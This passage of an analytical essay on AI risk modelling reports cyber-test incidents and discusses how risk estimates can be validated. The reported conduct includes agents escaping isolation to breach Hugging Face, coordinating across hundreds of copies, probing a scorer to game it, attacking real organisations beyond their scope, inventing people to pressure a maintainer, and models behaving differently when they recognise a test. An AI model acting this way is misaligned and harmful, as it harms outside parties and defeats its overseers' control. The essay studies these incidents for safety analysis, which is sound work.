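Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own behaviour came from an evaluation. It classified as evaluations at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional evaluations, 5.4% of those from real conversations and 5.1% of those from replayed ones.

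There is also evidence that AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of tests of models' behaviour. The problem may be growing, as OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes more signs of this awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

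A risk estimate depends more on how much an AI model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test than on whether it changes at all. If a model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves 1% of the time when it doesn't think it is being tested, the evaluator will measure a failure rate of 0.1%. The rate in real use, where the model has no reason to suspect a test, would be 1%, ten times higher.

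### Recording the conditions on an evaluation card

Readers can make such corrections only if evaluators publish the conditions, and most don't. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with.

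The proposed remedy is a standard record for every result. The underlying framework has five parts, which cover an evaluation from design to publication. A public website fills in as much of the record as it can from existing sources, shows whether the developer or an outsider ran the test, and warns readers when two scores come from different setups. Evaluators don't have to complete every field, which should help adoption but also lets them leave out the awkward ones.

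A card for the Astra test might look like this, with a column added for what an estimate of the released system's risk would still need:

| Part of the framework | Entry for the Astra test | Still needed for the released system |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Does the AI model attack targets outside its task when nobody asks? | How many real tasks offer the same opportunity |
| Before execution | Simulated tools and people; Astra may have recognised the simulation | Its behaviour when nothing suggests a test |
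| Execution | Cyber classifiers off; automated replies to requests for permission; some runs with stricter limits | What share of attacks the released safeguards stop |
| Lifecycle | Pre-release version | Changes made before release and since |
| Reporting | 29.2% of runs, measured by UK AISI | Tasks per day, and damage per attack |

The framework mainly covers the middle column, because Reuel and colleagues designed it to document evaluations. The right-hand column has to come from the developer, which knows its traffic and safeguards, and from people who study the targets. A developer that can't fill in an entry could publish a range instead and show how much the risk estimate changes across it.

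## Comparing assumed deployment with incidents and recorded use

Once a developer has written down its deployment assumptions, an analyst can check them against what people and AI systems actually do. For each assumption, the analyst identifies an observation that would contradict it and where that observation would be recorded. Incident reports describe particular failures, usage records show what people ask for and how often, and threat intelligence covers attackers whom developers or security companies have caught. The risk model needs correcting if the contradicting observation is found, but its absence supports the assumption only if somebody looked where it would have been recorded.

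An evaluator should state beforehand what observation would show that an assumption is false, because people can explain away almost any incident afterwards. A developer that had assumed "the test is isolated" could say after a breach that the test was isolated except for one service. It couldn't make that defence if it had instead written "no agent in this test will reach the public internet".

| Assumption | What would contradict it | Where to look | Part of the risk model |
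|---|---|---|---|
| Agents under test can't reach outside systems | One reaches the internet | Network logs | Chance that safeguards fail together |
| Agents attack only the test's own targets | One attacks a real organisation | Transcripts, reports from victims | Failure rate, damage |
| Staff stop a test when a warning comes | They see the warning and let it run | Incident timelines | Response time |
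| Agents break in only when the task is hacking | One breaks in during ordinary research | Transcripts of other tasks | Number of uses that could go wrong |
| A person directs each step of an attack | AI carries out most of the steps | Threat reports | Attempts per attacker |

Events in 2025 and 2026 contradicted all five.

### Isolation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal package service. They found previously unknown flaws in that service, reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

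OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart, but they exchanged messages through the same package service, so both separations failed through one component. An analyst who had multiplied the chance of an escape by the chance of unauthorised contact between agents, as if they were independent, would have repeated the mistake in the earlier fault tree, where a shared cause made a joint failure 500 times as likely.

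Contact between agents also undermines any estimate based on testing them one at a time. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the others. Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

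The tasks were part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and some of these were probably impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% came from this group, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. A failure rate averaged over all 898 tasks would hide this difference and would poorly predict the failure rate in a deployment with a different share of broken tasks.

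OpenAI describes the agents as looking on Hugging Face for solutions to copy, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. METR's explanation seems better supported, because the agents had worked out how to generate correct answers within hours of setting up the board. They held back because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got the answers. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

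The assumption about staff also failed. By late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After agents had gained administrator access to the package service, OpenAI took it offline on 5 July. It resumed cyber tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

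As in the earlier STPA example of a late shutdown, the monitor worked and people read the alert, but the command to stop came too late. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation about a week later, after an alert about a different intrusion into its own systems. By then, Hugging Face had announced the breach.

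### Scope and configuration in other tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 runs ended in unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Claude's prompt described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the access open. In the worst case, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

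Claude reached the internet without having to break out of isolation, and it used only basic techniques once online. A risk model that estimated the chance of an accident from the AI model's ability to defeat isolation would have missed this path. The relevant probability was that of two companies misunderstanding each other about a network setting, which no capability evaluation measures.

The incidents also complicate the earlier worry that AI models behave better when they recognise a test. Claude attacked real systems because it mistook them for part of a test. The oldest of the three models continued even after recognising that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 suspected this early on but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic sees this as consistent with improvement, but acknowledges that three incidents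 in three different scenarios aren't a controlled comparison.

The bzh.life article *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* reports a similar accident at Google, whose Gemini model gained access to the systems of three real companies during a cyber test in May 2026. This too contradicts the assumption that an agent will attack only the targets in the exercise.

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and didn't expect them to use it against real people. In late July, it ran one cyber challenge 122 times with seven AI models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. A human maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting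 real-world harm.

| AI model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The 21% rate is less certain than it appears because the nine runs were not independent failures. One agent left behind accounts and messages that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity.

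In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. These runs resemble the impossible tasks at OpenAI, and an accident model should probably use a separate failure rate for tasks that can't be done as instructed. The rate for other tasks shouldn't be zero, because some of UK AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

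### What testing accidents show about ordinary use

None of these rates belongs in a risk model of a released product. The tests ran without the developers' usual cyber safeguards and gave the agents hacking tasks. Many of OpenAI's agents could also use far more compute than its customers can buy, and those that could work longer were more likely to join the message board. Anthropic states that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI's production software and instructions reduced the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

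That is a large reduction, but OpenAI measured it itself, after the incident and on the same benchmark. The volume of ordinary use could still outweigh it. If 1 test run in 1,000 led to an attack on a real system, a developer that did 50,000 test runs would expect 50 attacks. If safeguards then cut the rate to 1 in 100,000, and customers gave the released system 10 million comparable tasks, the developer would expect 100 attacks from those tasks. The customers' tasks may not be comparable, though, since most people never ask an agent to hack anything.

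The accidents are much better evidence about testing, which is itself a deployment. Before release, the developer may have run the same AI model thousands of times with its safeguards off and able to reach real organisations. The risk model therefore needs to start before release, with a separate scenario for testing in which the developer's own staff are the users and outsiders are among the possible victims.

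### The Medicare portal

In September 2026, the Australian government announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. In the first accounts, the agent seemed to have been in ordinary use. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that OpenAI had been researching public spending on medicine online, and that its models were looking up answers to questions about Australia.

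Later evidence indicates that the Medicare breach occurred during OpenAI's development work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the breach happened during the evaluation of an unreleased AI model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes documents that the government released on 23 November about an internal agent without the usual public safeguards. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs.

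So no customer was involved, but it is still unclear whether the run was for evaluation or training. OpenAI spoke of evaluation to the Australian inquiry, while KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company has since added precautions to its training environments. The difference matters because training can make the behaviour more common. In the work that preceded the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found cases in which an AI model was rewarded after tampering with its surroundings, which can teach it to tamper again.

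In the Medicare case, an agent was given a research question of the kind a customer might ask. Nobody had asked it to hack anything, but when it was denied some information on the portal, it found a way in. An accident model that counts only security work as exposure is therefore too narrow, which the cyber tests had not shown. The case does not provide a failure rate for released products, because the AI model and safeguards differed from those in released products.

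The harm was minor. OpenAI found that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but found no sign that it had seen patient records. The response was slow. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August, but it did not email a public address for security tip-offs until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of it nine days later.

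Official accounts of the case also changed. The deputy prime minister first described the agent's contact with three other government sites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's, as "entirely normal". According to the November documents, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to Medicare. An analyst who recorded the case in September would have had to revise the record in November.

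### Attackers who hand over the work

Records of misuse come mostly from companies that catch attackers using their products. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

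Published risk scenarios had mostly assumed more human involvement. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's case study treated AI as an assistant that answers a hacker's technical questions. Jackson and colleagues note that the established frameworks for quantifying cyber risk were built around human attackers and don't account for AI systems that act on their own. If people make only a few decisions per target, the number of targets a group can attack depends less on how many skilled people it has.

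SaferAI's espionage scenario got the type of attacker roughly right, but it assumes one kind of target, whereas the group in Anthropic's report targeted many kinds. That group's campaign also casts doubt on the simulated experts' suggestion that AI might slow down such skilled attackers. It doesn't refute their estimate that AI reduces the danger, because nobody knows how many organisations the group would have attacked without AI.

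The figure of 80% to 90% is the share of the work done by AI, which is different from uplift. If AI does 90% of the work, each person could in principle handle ten times as many targets, but only if labour was what limited the group. Claude also sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. Anthropic published few of the technical details that outsiders would need to verify its account.

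In February 2026, Amazon's security researchers described much weaker attackers. They reported that a Russian-speaking individual or small group with limited technical skill had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. When these attackers met stronger defences, they moved on to easier targets, which supports the earlier argument that defending one route or one victim may mainly redirect an attack. The campaign also suggests that the number of attempts can grow greatly without any improvement in the hardest skills, which most cyber benchmarks test.

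Neither case resembles the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face together. OpenAI expects criminals to copy that approach, and warns organisations not to assume that an attack follows a single sequence of steps. Parallel attempts would change the result of SaferAI's ransomware example, where about 11% of attempts get as far as locking the files. If a group of agents could pursue ten independent routes at once, each with that chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be about 69%. The routes would probably share some obstacles, so the real figure would be lower. For now, a risk model should treat criminal use of this approach as a forecast based on an accident.

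### How good the records are

Victims often don't know about an incident. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed Claude's intrusions. OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, but only a handful of cases have a published account.

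Developers therefore decide much of what enters the record. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, and that the company was writing a voluntary disclosure framework. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. OpenAI told the inquiry that it now monitors training in real time, and that it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. If reporting improves, the number of recorded accidents may rise even as accidents become rarer.

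A developer that does publish has reasons to present itself well. Both OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise that their products have safeguards the tests lacked, and Anthropic lists how its incidents differed from OpenAI's. These claims may well be true, but *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) labels both companies' factual claims as preliminary unless somebody else has corroborated them, which seems the right way to treat them in a risk model.

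METR's investigation provides some of that corroboration, within limits. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's response. The transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and couldn't rule out that the model had lied. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether training had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

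Incident databases can also introduce errors. The OECD entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, is dated 1 September but covers events between April and July. Counting accidents by entry date would place these at least a month late. The apparent order of events can also depend on who disclosed first. bzh.life describes Google's accident in May as the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April.

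Risk estimates also depend on what is counted. The Hugging Face breach can be counted as one incident, about 700 agents, or roughly 17,600 hostile actions. The last figure is from eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. A risk model that uses one of these units for frequency and another for damage can be wrong by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

### Ten incidents and two rates

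Even a perfect count of incidents doesn't give a rate without a denominator. Siddik points out that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's account establishes how often such incidents recur. Anthropic's figures give a rate of six in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, but that total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access. If only 1,000 of those runs had the faulty setup, the rate for that setup would be six in 1,000, or about 1 in 167.

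The effect on a forecast can be very large. Suppose a developer learns of ten cases in one year where its agents accidentally attacked outside systems. The agents did 100 million tasks that year, including 200,000 security tasks with open internet access, and all ten cases happened during the security tasks. A customer plans to run 10,000 security tasks under the same conditions.

| Exposure counted | Number of tasks | Accident rate | Accidents the customer should expect |
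|---|---|---|---|
| All agent tasks | 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 |
| Security tasks with open internet access | 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 |

Both rates are correct for the tasks they count, but they differ by a factor of 500. Chance matters much less than the choice of tasks, since ten observed accidents are consistent with a long-run average of about 5 to 18 a year. If the developer had missed half of the accidents, both true rates would only be twice as high. The second rate is clearly better for this customer because it comes from the same kind of work.

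A customer whose agents only do ordinary research would want the accident rate for the other 99.8 million tasks, where the developer knows of no accidents. If the developer had searched all of them and would have recognised an accident, the 95% upper limit on that rate would be about 1 in 33 million. If it had reviewed only the security tasks, as a developer might after a breach in a cyber test, the count of zero would be no evidence about that rate, and a case like the Medicare breach could be among the tasks nobody had checked.

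## Validating a risk model when the worst outcomes have not occurred

There are no recorded cases of the harms that worry people most, such as a pandemic started with the help of AI. This makes it hard to validate a risk model, which means checking its claims against observations that weren't used to build it. Insurers can validate a flood model because they have records of floods. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describe a dilemma with AI risk models. Nobody can show that a model is valid without comparing it with outcomes, but developers and regulators want the model so that they can prevent those outcomes. The workshop didn't resolve this, though the participants suggested several partial checks.

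### What quiet years can show

If catastrophes happen at random, at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a quiet period of that length would have only a 5% chance of happening:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3 / T

Three years without a catastrophe put an upper limit of about one a year on the rate. To support a claim of a rate below 1 in 10,000 a year, an analyst would need about 30,000 comparable years without a catastrophe. If half of all such events went unnoticed, the analyst would need about 60,000.

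Nuclear engineers can collect years of experience faster by pooling data from many reactors, since 400 reactors running for one year give 400 reactor-years. This works much less well for frontier AI. Copies of the same AI model share its flaws, so a thousand customers using it aren't a thousand independent trials. New releases also have new abilities, which makes earlier years less comparable. An analyst who counted only the four months since the latest release would calculate an upper limit of nine catastrophes a year.

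Years without a catastrophe provide some evidence about the risk, and Bayes' rule quantifies it. Suppose two risk models initially seem equally plausible, one with an annual catastrophe rate of 1 in 10 and the other with a rate of 1 in 1,000.

| What happens | Chance if the rate is 1 in 10 | Chance if the rate is 1 in 1,000 | Probability of the higher rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe in 3 years | 74% | 99.7% | 43% |
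| No catastrophe in 10 years | 37% | 99% | 27% |
| One catastrophe in 3 years | 22% | 0.3% | 99% |

A single catastrophe would nearly settle whether the pessimistic or the optimistic risk model is right, but three years without one barely change the odds. So a developer can't cite a clean record to show that the pessimistic model is wrong, nor can a critic claim that the optimistic one has failed.

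### Why a good match doesn't prove a risk model right

Even a long record of outcomes would leave some doubt. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argue that nobody can prove that a numerical model of a natural system is true. Such proof is possible only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where people define every symbol. A groundwater simulation depends on incomplete measurements of rock and soil, and on assumptions about what lies between them. Natural systems are open in this sense, and so are criminal markets and hospitals.

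When a prediction fails, scientists know that something is wrong, though they may not be able to tell which assumption is to blame. When it succeeds, a different set of assumptions might have produced the same result, or two errors might have cancelled out. The earlier estimate of $10 million a year shows why this matters. Suppose police records confirm the $10 million. It could come from 100 actors with a 5% chance of success, or from 500 actors with a 1% chance, if everyone makes two attempts a year and each success does $1 million of damage. Both risk models fit the records perfectly. If AI then raises the chance of success to 10% for everyone, they disagree by a factor of five:

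100 × 2 × 0.10 × $1,000,000 = $20 million a year

500 × 2 × 0.10 × $1,000,000 = $100 million a year

Oreskes and colleagues also criticise a common test in which hydrologists adjust a simulation until it fits half of their data, then compare it with the other half and call a match "verification". In practice, the second comparison usually leads to further adjustments, so it becomes part of the fitting. A simulation that fits past data can also predict the future poorly. A review of five studies that checked old groundwater forecasts found that none of the forecasts had been accurate. Some of the scientists had misunderstood the system they were modelling, and others hadn't foreseen how conditions would change.

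By the standard this argument sets, nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis, as Oreskes and colleagues accept, so the standard can't separate a good risk model from a bad one. Part of the dispute is about what "validation" means. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists called validation essential, some called it impossible, and some said it could only show a model to be wrong. Oreskes and colleagues prefer to speak of confirmation, which comes in degrees and grows with the number and variety of successful predictions. They also think simulations are useful for exploring "what if" questions and identifying the measurements most needed. They advise scientists to be suspicious when somebody asks them to validate a result chosen in advance. A developer's risk team may face such a request when the release date is already fixed.

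### Results that hold only inside the risk model

Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, describe the mistake of reading real-world probabilities directly from a simulation. They use "model-land" to mean an imaginary world in which a simulation's assumptions hold perfectly and researchers test simulations against other simulations. If 5% of the runs end in disaster, the chance of disaster is 5% only in model-land. Anyone who presents that figure as a real probability is implicitly judging that the simulation has no structural errors.

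A simulation gives zero probability to any event it can't represent, however likely that event is in reality. Thompson and Smith give the example of the economic models that central banks used before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, many of which had no financial sector and so may have had no way to produce a banking collapse. Adding the missing part afterwards doesn't make the next forecast reliable, because something else may be missing. A cyber risk model that assumes a human attacker behind every attack could have the same problem if the worst losses come from AI agents that nobody told to attack.

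Thompson and Smith propose two ways to judge how well a model's results apply to the real world. For "weather-like" tasks, where forecasters soon learn whether they were right, they can repeatedly predict data they haven't seen and record how accurate the predictions were. For "climate-like" tasks, where the outcome comes too late or only once, experts have to estimate numerically how far to trust the simulation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did this in 2013. Its climate models gave a range containing 90% of their results for the global temperature in 2100, but its experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling in that range.

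The same correction would make a large difference to the results of a cyber risk model. In the earlier example with four uncertain multipliers, 90% of the simulated results fell between $11 million and $20 million a year, leaving about a 5% chance of more than $20 million. If experts gave that range only a two-thirds chance of containing the real average, and split the remaining third equally between values above and below it, the chance of more than $20 million would rise to about 17%. Nobody could check that judgement either, but it is better than an unstated assumption that the risk model is perfect.

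AI risk includes both kinds of task. Invoice fraud and ordinary ransomware happen often enough for yearly forecasts, while forecasting a pandemic or a lasting loss of control is the climate-like task. A risk team's good record on fraud would therefore not show that its pandemic estimate deserves trust.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The nuclear industry faced this problem before any American power plant had had a major accident. In August 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that it had begun a study of reactor risk, which would help legislators decide whether to extend the law on liability for nuclear accidents. The staff used event trees to trace how accidents could unfold and fault trees to estimate how often safety systems would fail. They circulated a draft in April 1974, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the final Reactor Safety Study in October 1975.

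In its press release on the results, the commission confidently put the yearly chance that a reactor accident would kill a person living near a plant at 1 in 5 billion. It also claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) disputed these conclusions, as did other critics. After Congressman Morris Udall also expressed misgivings, the commission set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis.

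Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the study's method but criticised its numbers. They couldn't tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low, because they found errors in both directions. The study's staff had handled shared causes of failure badly, which probably made the estimate too low. But the staff had also made many cautious assumptions and hadn't accounted for operators improvising in an emergency, as those at the Browns Ferry plant had done. The reviewers were certain only that the study had understated its uncertainty, though they couldn't say by how much.

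Lewis and colleagues also found the study so hard to follow that outsiders couldn't review it properly. They were unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added almost nothing to the risk. The executive summary, the part most people read, described the contents poorly and didn't emphasise the uncertainty enough.

The commission accepted these findings on 18 January 1979. It withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the overall estimate of accident risk as reliable, in a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. It kept the method, and staff could still use the estimates to compare designs or find the most important accident sequences if they took the criticisms into account, but they couldn't make the estimates the main basis for a regulatory decision. The commission also told staff to attach the Lewis review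 to any copies of the study they sent out in future.

People disagreed about what the commission had done. On American television, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* said the government had admitted that some of its reassurances were unfounded. The commission maintained, in its reply to a letter of 23 January 1979, that it had not withdrawn support for the study but had accepted the Lewis review (summary released by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2024). Both descriptions are partly right, since the commission rejected the study's total risk estimate but kept much of the analysis behind it.

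Ten weeks after the policy statement, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling.

### Two readings of Three Mile Island

The Reactor Safety Study had concluded that routine disturbances, small coolant leaks and human errors were important contributors to risk, when regulators were mostly concerned with large pipe breaks. All three played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island. Lewis and colleagues had already complained in 1978 that the commission's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect this finding. On this reading, the study had identified the right problem despite its imperfect numbers, and the regulator had paid too little attention.

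The accident also made the study's estimate of the total core melt frequency less credible. The central estimate was about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of a core melt in the first few hundred reactor-years of American operation was only 1% to 3%. The accident doesn't refute the estimate, because unlikely events happen and the staff had analysed two other reactors in detail.

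One accident is limited evidence for the first reading too. Suppose the study's staff thought that 70% of core melts would involve small leaks and human error, while regulators thought 20% would. An accident of that kind would favour the staff's estimate over the regulators' by 3.5 to 1. That is a reason to study small leaks, but it does not help determine whether core melts happen once in 2,000 reactor-years or once in 20,000.

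The commission had partly anticipated this problem, telling staff to mention how hard it is to place high confidence in estimates "well below the values set by experience". By the earlier rule, 300 reactor-years without a core melt give an upper limit of 1 in 100, which is 200 times the study's estimate. Any estimate below that limit depended on fault trees, component data and judgement. Frank von Hippel, a member of the review group, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a core-melt rate so far below the limit.

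Later experience allows a better comparison, though the result depends on what one counts. By 2011, power reactors worldwide had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. At a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, one would expect about 0.7 core melts in that time. The severe accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged five reactor cores.

| What one counts | Number | Chance of at least that many at 1 in 20,000 |
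|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 5 | 0.1% |
| Accidents | 3 | 4% |
| Accidents, leaving out Chernobyl | 2 | 16% |

Three of the five reactors were at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled the cooling at all three. These weren't independent failures, so counting each reactor separately exaggerates how far off the study's estimate was. The study also didn't cover Chernobyl's type of reactor, and stopping the count in 2011, just after an accident, makes the record look worse. The record probably shows that the estimate was too low for the world's reactors, but not how wrong it was for the American plants the study described.

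Fukushima also supports Lewis and colleagues' doubts about the claim that earthquakes contributed negligibly to risk, since an earthquake caused the tsunami. The study's staff had been right about small leaks, but this doesn't mean they were right about the events they dismissed.

For AI, the nuclear record seems to support building risk models while distrusting their total risk estimates. AI analysts are also in a weaker position than the nuclear staff were, because valves and pumps had failure records, reactor designs changed slowly, and reactors did not act to evade their safety systems.

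### Checks that don't need a catastrophe

Analysts can still test parts of a risk model and how easily its conclusions change. Some of these tests compare the model with real-world evidence, but others check only whether it is consistent with itself.

| Check | What a pass would show | What it would leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| Test single links | One estimated step agrees with a trial | How the steps combine, and steps nobody can safely test |
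| Predict past cyber losses | The risk model works for conditions like those on record | New kinds of attack, and losses larger than any on record |
| Count near misses | The early steps happen about as often as expected | The last steps before catastrophe |
| Have another team rebuild it | The result depends little on who did the work | Mistakes that both teams share |
| Vary the inputs | Plausible errors in the numbers don't change the conclusion | Anything missing from the risk model |
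| See whether rankings hold | The order of risks or defences survives changes in the inputs | Whether the order is right, and how large the risks are |
| Run several risk models side by side | Different structures lead to similar results | Assumptions that all of them make |

#### Single links

Jackson and colleagues suggest using randomised trials to test part of a risk model. The analyst writes down her estimate for a step, such as how much AI helps a novice hacker complete a challenge, and compares it with the trial's result. She does this before using the result to update the estimate, because a trial can't test an estimate that has already been adjusted to fit it.

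In biology, forecasters expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the core laboratory tasks, but only 5.2% did. This tested people's forecasts, though a risk model that used those forecasts for its laboratory step would have failed too. The failure was useful because it showed which step needed correcting.

A pass would be less informative. Suppose a risk model multiplies four estimates, and trials confirm two of them to within 20%. If each of the other two could be wrong by a factor of five, the product could still be wrong by a factor of 5 × 5 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 36. Researchers also tend to test the estimates that are cheap and safe to test, which may not be the most uncertain.

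#### Past cyber losses

Cybercrime is the best area in which to try a full comparison of a risk model's predictions with outcomes. An analyst could build a model from records up to 2021, predict the number of ransomware attacks and the losses in 2022, and only then look at the results. Repeating this for several years would be better, since one good prediction might be luck.

SaferAI's researchers haven't published such a check of their nine cyberattack risk models. Comparing the baselines with the records they came from would show only that the researchers copied the numbers correctly.

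The records may be too poor for a demanding test. Jackson and colleagues report large differences between sources, especially in their estimates of damage. If one source puts a year's losses at $4 million and another at $20 million, a risk model that predicts $5 million and one that predicts $18 million could both be judged to have passed. Predicting the number of attacks may be easier than predicting their cost, if everyone counts attacks the same way.

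Estimates of uplift will become harder to test as criminals build AI into their ordinary work, because analysts will have fewer attacks that they can confidently say happened without it. Jackson and colleagues think measuring uplift may eventually require trials with recruited participants. Older records would still help check the baseline, but a risk model that predicts pre-AI crime very well could be wrong about the effect of AI.

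#### Near misses

Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so they can provide evidence sooner. Suppose a catastrophe needs five steps, and each has a 1 in 10 chance once the earlier ones have happened. In 10,000 cases where the first step could begin, one would expect:

| Steps completed | Expected cases |
|---|---|
| At least one | 1,000 |
| At least two | 100 |
| At least three | 10 |
| At least four | 1 |
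| All five | 0.1 |

An analyst who found 100 cases that had completed three steps, instead of about 10, would know, probably long before a catastrophe, that the early estimates were too low. But even if the counts for the first three steps matched the risk model exactly, they would provide no evidence about the fifth. The final safeguard might stop 90% of the remaining cases, as the model assumes, or almost none.

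Jackson and colleagues note that precursor events for AI catastrophes are not well documented. The breaches during cyber tests in 2026 are among the best recorded, and they contradicted several deployment assumptions. They are much less useful for checking rates, because outsiders rarely know how many runs could have gone wrong in the same way. No developer seems to have published a predicted number of near misses and then compared it with the actual count.

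#### Independent rebuilding

Two teams that receive the same description of an AI system and the same evidence should reach similar estimates if the method is reliable. In ASSURANCE, a European chemical industry exercise around the turn of the century, seven teams separately assessed the risk from the same ammonia storage plant. They largely agreed on which accidents would have the worst consequences, but their estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed widely, in some cases by orders of magnitude. A regulator with a fixed limit on risk could therefore approve or reject the same plant depending on which team it hired.

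The ammonia teams were assessing a physical plant made of familiar equipment, an advantage that AI teams would lack. No one seems to have published a case of two teams independently building a full risk model of the same AI scenario. The closest example is SaferAI's comparison of human and simulated experts, whose estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Both groups filled in the same risk model, so the comparison tested only how the source of the estimates affected the results. Two teams that also chose their own steps and scenarios would probably disagree more.

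If the teams did agree, the strength of that evidence would depend on how independent they were. Teams that read the same threat reports and hire the same few experts may repeat each other's mistakes. Simulated experts add a problem that Jackson and colleagues call circularity, because the technology producing the estimates is the same technology whose risk is in question. A second team running the same AI model would provide little independent confirmation.

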